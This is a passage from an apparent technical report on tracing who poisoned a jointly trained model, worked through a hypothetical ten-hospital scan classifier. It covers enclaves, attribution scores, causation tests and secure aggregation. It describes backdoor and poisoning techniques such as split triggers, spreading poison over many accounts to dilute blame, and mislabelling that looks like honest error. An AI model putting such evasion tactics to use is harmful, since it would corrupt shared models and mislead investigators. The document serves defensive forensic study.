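Gu and colleagues expected in 2018 that machine-learning chips would soon have enclaves. By 2025, Nvidia's H100 had one, and Microsoft and Google rented it to customers in their clouds. The H100's enclave works with one on an ordinary processor and encrypts everything that passes between the two. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its memory or the direct links between chips. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, but when that paper appeared no cloud provider offered it with its enclave enabled.

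Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much an enclave slows a server with eight Blackwell chips. Training models of around 40 billion parameters took 11% to 13% longer inside the enclave, and 24% longer in a lower-precision number format. Running a well-configured model was 1% to 3% slower. The arithmetic hardly slowed down, and the training slowdown came entirely from encrypting traffic between the chips. Training a small scan classifier that fits on one chip might therefore slow down even less, although Asad and Grunseid didn't test that. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but didn't check whether the protection holds.

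Tracing should slow down inside an enclave by about as much as training does, since it mostly consists of forward and backward passes through the network. The estimates below use one ordinary training run as the unit, count a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass, and add 13% for the enclave.

| Method | When the cost arises | Without an enclave | In an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalTrain's fingerprints (12 training passes) | Once | 0.03 | 0.03 |
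| UTrace's checkpoints (30 training passes) | Once | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| *MAGIC* | Every incident | 3–5 | 3.4–5.7 |
| TRAK | Once | About 20 | About 23 |

The estimate for TRAK assumes training about 20 models, the number Wahdany and colleagues say it requires. Even *MAGIC* would be practical for ten hospitals whose classifier trains overnight. These methods take far less time than UTrace, which needs weeks under MPC.

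No published system seems to run training-data attribution inside an enclave with a graphics processor, although a company may have built one privately. Judging by these estimates, computing power isn't the obstacle. The hospitals would have to agree on the tracing program and its query rules before the first scan arrived, so that attestation covered the program and rules as well as the training code. An operator who could load a new program later could load one that copied out the scans.

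## When several contributors share the poison

The tracing program that the ten hospitals approve has to allow for more than one culprit. The obvious test, which Camel approximates, is to remove each hospital's data in turn and check whether the error goes away. This test fails if two hospitals each supply enough poison to cause the error alone, because removing either one's data leaves the error in place.

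Suppose the marked-scan backdoor appears whenever the training data contain at least 100 poisoned scans, and hospitals four and eight both supply some. If each supplies 60, removing either hospital's data leaves only 60, so the backdoor disappears and the test implicates both. If each supplies 100, the backdoor survives the removal of either one, so the test implicates neither, even though both supplied more poison than in the first case.

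The sharp threshold makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but real backdoors don't have one. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, and the success rate presumably climbs somewhere in between.

### Parts, copies and borrowed names

Write v(S) = 1 if the backdoor appears when only the contributors in group S poison their data, and v(S) = 0 if it doesn't. Contributors can share the poison in three ways:

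- Parts that work only together: v = 1 for all the culprits, but v = 0 if any one of them is missing. The case of 60 and 60 is an example.
- Copies that each suffice alone: v = 1 for every single culprit. The case of 100 and 100 is an example.
- One attacker behind several accounts: the same person or organisation controls several contributors' accounts, and their data may be parts or copies. An attacker who spreads 100 scans over five accounts has made five parts, but an investigator who discovers the common control can treat them as one culprit.

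If three hospitals each contribute 60 poisoned scans, none contributes enough to create the backdoor alone. But the backdoor survives the removal of any one hospital's scans, because the remaining 120 are enough.

Accounts with different owners can also submit poison from the same source. If hospitals four and eight use the same labelling company and one of its employees tampers with the scans, both hospitals unknowingly submit that employee's poison.

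### Distributed backdoors

In 2020, Chulin Xie and colleagues introduced the distributed backdoor, a shared attack on federated learning. They divided a trigger, such as a pattern of small bars, among several malicious clients, and each client trained on one piece. They reported that the resulting backdoor was stronger, lasted longer and was harder to detect than one planted by a single client with the whole trigger.

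Many variations followed. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviews 19 studies of coordinated backdoors. Some attacks give the clients overlapping pieces, so the backdoor still works if a few clients drop out. This also protects the culprits from an investigator who removes one client at a time.

Lian and colleagues doubt the original claim because Xie and colleagues compared four attackers with one, and four attackers also send more poisoned updates. None of the 19 studies compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers all using the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues made that comparison in 875 training runs on image datasets, mostly with four attackers among 100 clients. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every setting where they measured the effect, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. When both versions were tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same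 attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, depending largely on where the pieces sat in the image. In a setting modelled on the original one, a single attacker that sent four poisoned updates had a success rate within 6.1 points of that of four attackers.

The same experiments tested whether the pieces work only together. Lian and colleagues counted a backdoor as a true composite if the whole trigger succeeded at least 80% of the time and no smaller combination of pieces succeeded more than 20% of the time. None of the 60 models trained on split triggers had a backdoor that met this definition. In 19 of them, a single piece succeeded at least 80% of the time. The median model responded to its best single piece 86% as often as to the whole trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the whole trigger.

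A distributed trigger seems to plant several overlapping backdoors rather than one backdoor in four parts. An investigator could therefore show the model one piece of the trigger at a time and run a separate traceback for each. Each traceback should lead to the client that trained on that piece, although Lian and colleagues didn't test this.

One attacker often achieved much less than four, so contributors can still be parts in the sense of the 60-and-60 example. A lone attacker usually has the whole pattern but too little poison. The experiments didn't compare four attackers with three, so they don't show how often removing one of the four would cure the model.

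### Four ways to assign responsibility

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This is the same test as removing one contributor at a time, and it fails when several contributors supply copies of the same poison. Lawyers illustrate the problem with two fires that merge and burn down a house. If each fire was big enough to destroy the house alone, neither was a but-for cause, so under this test no one caused the loss.

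The legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a fix, which Richard Wright developed in 1985 into the NESS test. An act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. If hospitals four and eight each contributed 100 poisoned scans, each hospital's scans form a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without them, so both hospitals are causes. If each contributed 60, both hospitals' scans are necessary elements of the sufficient set containing both, so both hospitals are again causes.

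The NESS test gives only a yes or a no, and the answer can depend on how an investigator divides up the conditions. Suppose it takes 100 poisoned scans to plant a backdoor, and hospital four supplies 100 while hospital eight supplies one. If each hospital's data count as a single condition, hospital four is the only cause. If each scan is a separate condition, hospital eight is also a cause, because its scan completes a sufficient set with 99 of hospital four's scans, even though it made no practical difference.

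Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, two computer scientists, proposed a degree of responsibility in 2004. It is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other contributors that one would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. With 60 and 60, the outcome already depends on each hospital, so k = 0 and both have responsibility 1. With 100 and 100, the backdoor depends on hospital four only after hospital eight's poison is gone, so k = 1 and both have responsibility 1/2. With ten hospitals supplying 100 each, the figure drops to 1/10. A culprit can therefore reduce its responsibility by recruiting others, even though its own data would have been enough. The formula also ignores quantities. If one hospital supplies 95 scans and another supplies five, both have responsibility 1.

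Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on dividing the gains of cooperation. Imagine the contributors joining the project one by one in a random order. A contributor's share is the average change it makes to v when it joins. For two hospitals, hospital four's share is

½ [v(four) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(four and eight) − v(eight)]

With 60 and 60, this is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. With 100 and 100, it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The shares always add up to the whole harm, which makes them convenient for dividing a bill, but they are the same in these two opposite cases.

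| Poisoned scans | But-for cause | NESS cause | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | Both | Both | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| 100 and 100 | Neither | Both | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| 60, 60 and 60 | None | All three | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| 95 and 5 | Both | Both | 1 each | 1/2 each |

Shapley shares have a worse problem when one attacker uses several accounts. In the case of 100 and 100, suppose hospital four's attacker splits its scans evenly between two accounts. Hospital eight then completes the backdoor in four of the six possible orders, and each small account completes it in one. Hospital eight's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the attacker's combined share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the attacker used 100 accounts with one scan each, hospital eight would get 99% of the blame.

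Calculating the shares by record instead of by account removes this loophole. Identical records get equal shares, so each hospital's responsibility is its fraction of the poisoned scans, however many accounts it uses. In the last row of the table, the shares become 95% and 5%. This seems the fairest way to divide a bill between proven culprits, and the NESS test seems the best way to decide who the culprits are. But counting poisoned records requires someone, or a program inside the enclave, to identify them.

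### UTrace with up to four culprits

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on CIFAR-10 photos with one to four of the ten contributors supplying poison. They kept the total amount of poison fixed and split it randomly among the guilty contributors. The table gives the percentage of guilty contributors accused under each method, with thresholds meant to result in accusations against 0.1% of innocent ones.

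| Attack | Method | One culprit | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | UTrace | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| | Unlearning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Subpopulation | UTrace | 72.2 | 63.5 | 47.1 | 24.0 |
| | Unlearning | 92.1 | 54.8 | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| Witches' Brew | UTrace | 50.0 | 18.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| | Unlearning | 25.0 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Sleeper Agent | UTrace | 35.3 | 26.1 | 16.0 | 0.2 |
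| | Unlearning | 79.4 | 47.2 | 23.1 | 9.4 |

Like the earlier single-culprit figures, these come from the 2024 version of the paper and are for gradient similarity alone, not the combined method of the 2025 revision.

The paper describes UTrace as resilient to poison spread across several contributors. On the Subpopulation attack, this is true only in comparison with unlearning. With four culprits, UTrace finds about one on average, while unlearning finds almost none.

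Adding culprits harms its ranking much less than its accusations. On the Subpopulation attack, the mean reciprocal rank (counting only the highest-ranked culprit) was 0.98 with one culprit and 0.99 with four, though ranking a culprit first is easier when there are more of them. An investigator would usually have the right names near the top but too little evidence to decide where the list of culprits ends. Spreading the poison probably lowers the scores, because each culprit's 32 highest-scoring records come from a pool of 250 poisoned records instead of 1,000.

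When eight of 20 contributors were poisoned, UTrace identified 60% of the poisoned ones in the Subpopulation attack and unlearning identified none. On BadNets, unlearning identified 100% and UTrace 43%.

### Why copies fool retraining but not similarity

UTrace's scoring formula doesn't count how many similar records exist. At a given checkpoint, hospital four's poisoned scans get the same scores whether hospital eight sent 100 poisoned scans or none. (More poison may change the checkpoints, since the model learns the backdoor sooner.) Two culprits with 100 scans each therefore both score high, whereas a removal test would clear them.

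Similarity can't show whether a contributor's poison made a difference. If other hospitals supply 1,000 poisoned scans and hospital eight adds 40, hospital eight's 32 highest-scoring records may all be poisoned, and it will look as guilty as the others even if its scans had little effect.

Rose and colleagues prove that removing one contributor at a time can fail completely as a test, even if the model is retrained from scratch each time, which is the most faithful form of removal. Suppose a network is flexible enough to fit both the clean data and the poison as well as possible at the same time. The same parameters then minimise the loss whether poison makes up 10% of the data or 1%. If a copy of the poison remains after one contributor is removed, the retrained model is as badly backdoored as before. Real training is less extreme, as the failed attacks with 100 documents show, but the result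 explains why more accurate unlearning wouldn't fix the one-at-a-time test.

Surprisingly, crude unlearning does better, because the "no knowledge" label that Camel gives a contributor's records contradicts the poison that the other culprits supplied. With C possible answers, the simplified analysis by Rose and colleagues gave a probability of 1/C for the attacker's answer after unlearning a lone culprit. When several culprits share the poison, the probability p becomes

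p + r (1/C − p)

where r is the share of the poison that the unlearned contributor supplied. Start with p = 0.999 and ten answers. Unlearning one of two equal culprits lowers p to 0.55, and unlearning one of four lowers it to 0.77. The loss on the wrong answer rises from 0.001 to 0.60 or 0.26, which is easy to spot. This fits unlearning's perfect detection of BadNets culprits.

The signal is weaker if the model assigns a lower probability to its mistake. With p = 0.5 and four culprits, unlearning one of them raises the loss only from 0.69 to 0.92, and ordinary variation between hospitals could hide that increase.

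### Testing groups of contributors

An investigator can catch copies of the poison by retraining the model without several contributors at once. Ten hospitals form 45 pairs. If fewer than half of the hospitals are malicious, there are 385 possible groups of culprits to test. Calculating Shapley shares requires results for all 1,024 groups, including the empty one. For a classifier that trains overnight, testing the pairs takes about six weeks, the 385 groups just over a year, and all 1,024 almost three years. With 20 hospitals, there are 431,909 possible groups of culprits that include fewer than half of the hospitals.

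UTrace's ranking could narrow the search. The investigator removes the top-ranked hospital and retrains, then removes the top two, and so on until the error goes away. With hospitals four and eight at 100 scans each, this takes two runs if the ranking is right. Retraining with only one of them put back, for each in turn, would then show that either alone is enough to cause the error. Because training is partly random, the investigator should repeat the runs the conclusion depends on.

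This shortcut can stop too early. If hospitals four, eight and nine each supplied 60 poisoned scans, excluding any two removes the backdoor, and the third stays in the project. Testing the third hospital alone doesn't expose it either, because removing it leaves 120 poisoned scans, enough for the backdoor to persist, and adding it to an otherwise clean project brings only 60, too few for the backdoor to appear. The investigator has to put one known culprit back and check which of the remaining hospitals restore the backdoor in combination with it.

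UTrace also assumes the one-half limit on malicious contributors. It looks for contributors whose scores stand out, so if six of ten hospitals collude, the honest ones may stand out instead. The assumption is reasonable for ten hospitals that know one another. It is much weaker in a federated project that trains on people's phones, where Lian and colleagues note that an attacker may control many compromised devices or invent identities.

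### Shifting the blame

Culprits may also try to make someone else look responsible. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single participant can inflate its own attribution score and change the relative scores of honest participants, without lowering the model's accuracy or alerting defences that look for unusual updates. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) tests attacks that raise the attacker's score or lower a chosen victim's, using scores related to Shapley values. Both papers concern scores that reward useful data, so an attacker wants a high one. In a traceback, the attacker would want a low score for itself and a high one for its victim. Neither paper shows that this works against a tool like UTrace.

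The evidence on unlearning is more direct. One of the backdoors Rose and colleagues designed to mislead unlearning-based tracing depends on the model's ordinary skill at the task, so unlearning an honest contributor's clean data weakens the backdoor too. This makes honest contributors look more suspicious and can move them up the ranking, although very few crossed the threshold for an accusation.

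A coalition could do more damage by adding to an honest hospital's mistake. Suppose hospital five's old machine has stamped 60 healthy scans, and one attacker adds ten poisoned scans from each of four accounts. The total reaches 100 and the backdoor appears. All five accounts are but-for causes and NESS causes, and dividing responsibility by record assigns 60% to hospital five. A similarity score would probably also rank it first. If marked scans score 0.9 and the rest follow the bell curve from the earlier example, the mean of the 32 highest scores is 0.9 for hospital five and about 0.5 for each of the attacker's accounts.

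A better measure of causation wouldn't clear hospital five, because its scans helped cause the error. The hospital needs evidence that its mark was an accident, and the investigator needs evidence that the other four accounts were working together.

### Dividing blame without individual proof

Sometimes an investigator can establish that poison was present but not who supplied how much. Courts faced a similar gap with DES, which doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages and which later caused cancer in some daughters of the women who took it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff couldn't show which of roughly 200 manufacturers had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved it couldn't have made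 those pills. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court denied that defence to companies that had sold DES for use in pregnancy.

Market-share liability fits joint training poorly, even though every project knows how much data each contributor supplied. In the DES cases, every company had sold the harmful drug, and the only doubt was whose pills had reached a particular patient. In the hospital project, most contributors probably did nothing wrong, and a hospital's share of the scans is weak evidence of whether it poisoned them. If hospital six supplied 50,000 scans and the other nine supplied 5,000 each, hospital six would pay more than half the damages because it supplied the most scans.

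The comparison works better once an investigator has proved that particular hospitals supplied poison. If hospitals four and eight each supplied 100 poisoned scans, nobody can say which hospital's scans caused a given misdiagnosis, and the question may have no answer. Both did wrong, so it is fair to divide the damages by their shares of the poison. If they planned the attack together, a court might instead hold each liable for the full amount, so that a patient could still collect all of it if one went bankrupt.

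The ten hospitals could also agree in advance to split the cost of a defective classifier according to the data each supplied. This would work as insurance, and patients would receive compensation without anyone accusing a hospital of poisoning.

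## Telling deliberate poisoning from an honest mistake

Hospital five, whose old machine stamped 60 healthy scans, helped cause the backdoor without meaning to, and a perfect traceback would still name it. Now suppose that a traceback leads to hospital four. Five explanations can leave the same trace in the training data:

- Someone at hospital four poisoned its data on purpose.
- Hospital four was careless. Its staff mislabelled scans or exported the wrong files, and nobody wanted the result.
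- Hospital four was honest, but an intruder got into its systems and added the poison.
- Hospital four's data are unusual but correct. The scans are real and the labels are right, but the model drew a false conclusion from something peculiar to that hospital.
- No data are at fault. The model misread a hard scan, and the traceback named the hospital whose scans resembled it most.

Traceback research tends to leave out errors that no attack caused. *Beware What You Autocomplete*, for instance, notes that unbalanced training data can also make a coding assistant go wrong, but it considers only errors that come from backdoors. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a general procedure for investigating AI incidents. Their list of possible causes includes a null hypothesis, in which a model that works as built produces a harmful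 output without any attack.

### CalTrain's mislabelled faces

Gu and colleagues used CalTrain to find the training images closest to a stamped photo of Eleanor Tomlinson. Six of the nine results were poisoned. The other three came from the ordinary training data and were photos of women mistakenly labeled as the actor A.J. Buckley.

Gu and colleagues then checked by hand the 1,000 images that this standard face dataset lists for Buckley. Only 49.7% showed him, 24.3% were obviously mislabeled, and the links to the remaining 26.0% no longer worked. So about a third of the images they could open were wrong, though nothing suggests that the people who compiled the dataset meant any harm.

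If one contributor had supplied the six stamped photos and another the three photos of women, CalTrain would have identified both, because it measures only how close each image is to the incident. Gu and colleagues say that their approach does not distinguish how bad data got into the training set. They told the two groups of photos apart by eye, which was easy because the stamp is visible.

They also conclude that the poisoned and mislabelled photos together caused the error, but they didn't retrain without the three photos to check. The stamp was probably enough, since a stamped photo of Ridley Scott was also misidentified and all nine of its neighbours were poisoned. If so, the second contributor would have had to explain itself despite not having caused the incident.

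Dead links would also cause trouble, because a contributor that can't produce a record looks as if it destroyed evidence, even though the record may have disappeared from the web.

### Why a score can't show intent

The argument has three premises:

1. An attribution score depends only on the training records, the training run and the incident. The formulas for TracIn, gradient aggregated similarity and FLForensics contain gradients, step sizes and nothing else.
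2. The same records can reach a project for different reasons. A saboteur, a careless clerk and an intruder could each submit the same hundred marked scans.
3. Intent is a matter of the reason, and the reason appears nowhere in the records.

If all three hold, the saboteur and the clerk get the same score, and improving the method will not separate them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating attribution results as indicators, not as automatic proof of causation. Even perfect proof of causation would not show whether the contributor acted deliberately.

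The premise most open to doubt is that the same records could come from either deliberate poisoning or an honest mistake. Some records are very unlikely to come from a mistake, so they are evidence of intent. But an investigator can recognise them only by knowing what honest contributors' data look like, and the score doesn't provide that knowledge.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats fairly realistically onto some of the cat photos in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and left the correct labels unchanged. A model trained on the altered collection tended to label a photo "cat" when someone added a hat to it. An attacker may not need to alter anything, because models trained on the ordinary version of ImageNet already lean towards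 "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a photo of something else.

Their own detector is built on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples containing it changes when one more such example is added to the training data. The assumption is sensible for cleaning a dataset but not for accusing anyone, because the stamp from hospital five's old machine might well be the strongest feature in the ten hospitals' scans.

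### Backdoors that nobody planted

Backdoors often arise without anyone planting them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models that their makers had trained on clean data and published online. They found 315 of these natural backdoors, at least one in every model, while existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of 50,000 test photos to the same wrong class. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip 90% of the test reviews. The main cause of the natural backdoors was the composition of the training data.

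If a model's training images always show cows on grass, it can learn to rely on the grass to recognise cows. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, uses this example and says that such natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. Someone can deliberately exploit a natural backdoor after the model is released, so an incident can involve an attacker even though every contributor is innocent.

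The best-developed test for telling deliberate poisoning from an honest mistake is EX-RAY (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). *EX-RAY* reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of the TrojAI competition had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The test compares the internal features that separate the victim class from the target class with those that the trigger activates. If the two sets largely overlap, the test classifies the trigger as natural. For example, a small patch showing a junco's eye and beak made a clean model mistake 78% of hummingbirds for juncos, and the eye and beak help distinguish the two birds.

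Adding EX-RAY to a leading backdoor scanner removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. However, EX-RAY tests whether a trigger is foreign to a class, not whether someone planted it deliberately. Suppose a model accidentally learned to associate a hospital scanner's stamp with healthy lungs. If the clean scans used for comparison came from other hospitals, EX-RAY would presumably classify the stamp as planted, because it is not part of what a healthy lung looks like.

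### Poison that looks like careless labelling

Deliberate poisoning can also look like ordinary carelessness. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack called FLIP, which changes labels but not images. With 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photos (3%) mislabeled, the model classified 99.7% of trucks overlaid with a faint wave pattern as deer. (When the trigger was a small patch in the corner, the paper's reproduction reached only 32.4%, against a published 99.9%.) A 3% error rate wouldn't stand out in practice, and the rate in Buckley's folder was eight times as high.

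The choice of classes can reveal such an attack. Of the 1,500 changed labels, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 were changed to "deer", and an honest labeller is unlikely to make that mistake a thousand times. An attack that relabels dogs as cats is harder to tell from honest error. Even a model trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats, compared with 0.1% of the trucks as deer.

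An investigator could also test whether it mattered which photos were mislabeled, by replacing those errors with the same number of random ones between the same two classes and retraining. If the backdoor disappears, someone probably chose the original photos carefully.

Checking labels against a model trained on the same labels works badly, because that model has been fitted to them. Dey and Islam scored each photo by how often its nearest neighbours had a different label, then measured how reliably this ranked wrong labels above right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the dog-to-cat attack, the check scored 0.546 using the poisoned model's features and 0.967 using those of a public image model not trained on those labels. With the public model's features, the check finds wrong labels well, but it doesn't show why they are wrong.

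*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack that would be even harder to tell from an honest mistake. All the poisoned examples come from a class the model doesn't know, and the attacker labels them as a class it does know. The model then treats the unknown class as a variety of the known one and, for example, classifies a foe as a friend. A hospital that had never diagnosed a rare lung disease and labelled every case of it "healthy" would submit the same kind of data.

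In federated learning, researchers have worked mainly on telling careless clients from those with rare data. They usually distrust examples with a high loss. *FedRG* (2026) points out that this method misses wrong labels, because models eventually memorise them and their loss falls, and that it discards difficult examples with correct labels, because their loss stays high. *FedPCA* (2025) compares each client's loss with a dispersion score, which is typically high for common data and low for rare data. A client with a high loss probably has rare data if its dispersion is low, and wrong labels if its dispersion is high.

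That would help clear an honest hospital with unusual patients, but it wouldn't separate carelessness from malice. *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction* (2024) observes that honest clients differ in how well they label their data, and that a malicious client might supply badly labelled data on purpose.

### Was there an attack at all?

Shan and colleagues distinguish poisoning from an honest mistake in the first round of their traceback, in which the model unlearns two groups of records in turn. A planted error depends on the poison, so at least one group should be irrelevant to it. An ordinary mistake depends on fine details of the whole model, so unlearning either group should disturb it. If neither group can be ruled out, the system reports that there was no poisoning and stops.

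The tests that produced no false alarms covered about 2,500 errors, of which 500 were ordinary mistakes and the rest were altered inputs. With no false alarms in 500 ordinary mistakes, the true false-alarm rate for such mistakes is probably below about 0.6%. But the tests didn't include natural backdoors, which the system might well wrongly flag as poison.

In federated learning, a check by Jia and colleagues correctly recognised 96% of 50 attack inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors. Its alarms are less reliable when attacks are rare. Suppose clinics report 1,000 misread scans, one of which comes from an attack. The check would probably catch that one, but it would also flag about 20 of the other 999, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. That share would be much lower if radiologists reported only errors that follow a pattern, such as a mark in the corner of the scan.

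Shan and colleagues also warn of false flags, where an attacker designs an incident so that the traceback blames an innocent supplier. They think this would be hard without access to the training data, and confidential training should help prevent that access. They still want a person to confirm the finding before anyone makes a lasting decision.

### Evidence of intent

The scores can't show whether a contributor acted deliberately, so an investigator has to look at how the records were created. Each kind of evidence has an innocent explanation.

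| Evidence | How strongly it bears on intent | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent mark that is missing from the original scanner files | Strong evidence that someone added it | Export or anonymisation software stamped the copies |
| Invisible pixel changes that look computed to steer a model | Very strong evidence of a plan, but not of whose | An image supplier marked its pictures so that it could detect unauthorised training |
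| Labels that contradict the hospital's own diagnoses | Moderate, or strong if the errors all run one way | A shifted spreadsheet column, or diagnoses that doctors later revised |
| Marked scans that all arrived in one late batch | Weak | A new scanner, or a backlog that staff cleared before the deadline |
| Access logs that show who changed or uploaded the files | Strong on who did it, if nobody could edit the logs | A shared or stolen password |
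| The same mark in another hospital's data | Strong evidence against coincidence, weak evidence of collusion | The same make of scanner or the same labelling company |
| Someone gains from the error | Weak | Most errors benefit somebody, and a rival could have staged this one |

Invisible pixel changes are the hardest to explain as an honest mistake. Compression also alters pixels invisibly, but there is no reason to expect it to push a model towards one particular mistake. If the hospital still has its original files, the investigator can retrain with them in place of the submitted copies and see whether the error goes away.

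Most of this evidence shows that someone planted the poison, but not that the hospital did. Suppose that, before anyone opens the files, an accident is 50 times as likely as sabotage by the hospital, and a break-in is as likely as sabotage. The investigator then finds altered pixels and missing originals, which are 1,000 times as likely if someone planted the poison as if it was an accident. The odds of sabotage, break-in and accident go from 1 : 1 : 50 to 1,000 : 1,000 : 50. The chance of an accident is now about 2%, but the chance that the hospital did it is only 49%.

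More evidence of the same sort, such as suspicious labels, can't raise that figure above 50%, because an intruder would leave the same traces. Raising it higher requires evidence about people, such as logs, messages or testimony.

### A stamp from the cancer ward

Suppose the ten hospitals' classifier makes the opposite error and labels a healthy patient's scan "cancer". The scan has a small mark in one corner. The traceback finds 100 marked scans, all from hospital four and all labelled "cancer", while about 20% of the project's scans have that label.

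*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* offers a natural first check. That paper (2023) counts how often each word in a set of film reviews occurs with each label, and expresses the result as a z-score, the distance from the expected rate in standard deviations. Poisoned versions of the dataset contain obvious outliers. For the mark, with 100 of 100 scans labelled "cancer" against an expected 20%:

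z = (1 − 0.2) / √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 20

That is an enormous outlier, and it looks like poison. But suppose the marks come from a scanner on hospital four's cancer ward, where 96% of patients have cancer. The right comparison is then with the ward:

z = (1 − 0.96) / √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100) ≈ 2

An honest ward would be expected to have about four patients without cancer in 100 scans, and would have none about 1.7% of the time (0.96¹⁰⁰). A set of 100 cancer scans is therefore mildly suspicious but far from proof. The investigator can settle most of the remaining doubt at the hospital. If the mistake was honest, the mark should appear in the machine's original files, including those from before the project began, and biopsy results should confirm the labels. If the machine is still in use, it should also stamp every new scan.

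If someone planted the mark, the evidence depends on how careful they were. A crude saboteur marks healthy scans and labels them "cancer", so the biopsy results contradict the labels. A more careful one marks only real cancer scans, much as Khaddaj and colleagues added hats only to images of cats. The labels then agree with the hospital's records, and only the original files show that someone added the mark later.

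The hardest case is a saboteur who knows about the ward's stamp and makes sure the project receives plenty of the ward's scans. Every file is authentic and every label is correct. Because the data are identical to an honest hospital's, the only possible evidence of intent would be a message or a witness.

### When intent matters for the remedy

To repair the classifier, the hospitals mostly need to know which records caused the error. Retraining without those records, or with the corner cropped out of every scan, works the same way whether the mark was planted or accidental. Jia and colleagues did not need to know anyone's motives to weaken an attack by retraining without the accused clients.

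However, removing data can also discard correctly labelled examples. In one of Dey and Islam's tests, the label check deleted about 6% of the training set to remove an attack that had corrupted 3%, so at least about half of the deleted labels were correct. SPECTRE, an earlier defence, deleted 20% of every class. In three of the four attacks Dey and Islam studied, about a quarter of the backdoor's effect remained after the label check.

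Dropping all of hospital four's scans would remove many of the project's cancer cases. If the hospital meant no harm by its stamp, a better remedy would be to add scans of healthy patients with the same stamp. Liu and colleagues found that natural backdoors are harder to remove than planted ones. They recommend improving the data when the backdoor comes from a biased dataset, and tolerating it when two classes really look alike.

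Intent matters much more when the hospitals decide what to do with the rest of hospital four's data. If the hospital was careless, it can correct its labels and stay in the project. After a break-in, everything the intruder could have changed is suspect, but backups from before the break-in may be safe. If the hospital planted the backdoor deliberately, it may have planted others that nobody has triggered yet, so the other hospitals should remove all its data, including records that passed every test. Intent also affects punishment and damages.

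The hospitals can act before settling all this. They could agree at the start that any hospital a traceback identifies will sit out the next training run while someone examines its original files and logs, and that expelling it requires evidence of who altered the data. If the hospital is innocent, it will have missed one run, and patients like its own may have had a slightly worse classifier in the meantime.

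## How privacy techniques hide the culprit

The hospitals can suspend a suspect only if a traceback identifies one. Some privacy techniques erase the differences between hospitals that an investigator would need.

A culprit can't be identified when the evidence would look much the same whoever did it. More exactly, the evidence has one probability if hospital four planted the backdoor and another if hospital eight did. If the ratio of those probabilities is close to 1 for every pair of suspects, the evidence barely changes the odds between them, and a better analysis of the same evidence won't help.

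Some privacy techniques withhold evidence that could identify the culprit. For example, the scans inside an enclave may show that hospital four is responsible, even though the approved program doesn't release them. A new agreement, a court order or a tracing program can let the investigator use withheld evidence. If even the withheld evidence can't identify the culprit, the investigator needs another kind of evidence, which may not exist.

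### Three hospitals and their masks

Secure aggregation can prevent the server in federated learning from identifying a client. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* for phone keyboards that learn to predict the next word. A phone's update can reveal which words its owner typed, but the server only needs the sum of all the updates.

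Suppose three hospitals each have a single-number update, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 128 becomes 28 and −73 becomes 27. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | +37 and +81 | 28 |
| Two | 20 | −37 and +52 | 35 |
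| Three | 60 | −81 and −52 | 27 |

The server adds 28, 35 and 27 and gets 90, the same total as 10 + 20 + 60, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

If hospital one had the large update of 60, hospital three had 10, and their shared mask was 31 instead of 81, the three hospitals would still send 28, 35 and 27. All masks are equally likely, so the server's records fit both cases equally well. The same is true of any three updates that add up to 90.

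Without individual updates, the server can't calculate each client's FLForensics score. It can apply the same formula to the sum of the updates to get the clients' total score, but it can't work out each client's share.

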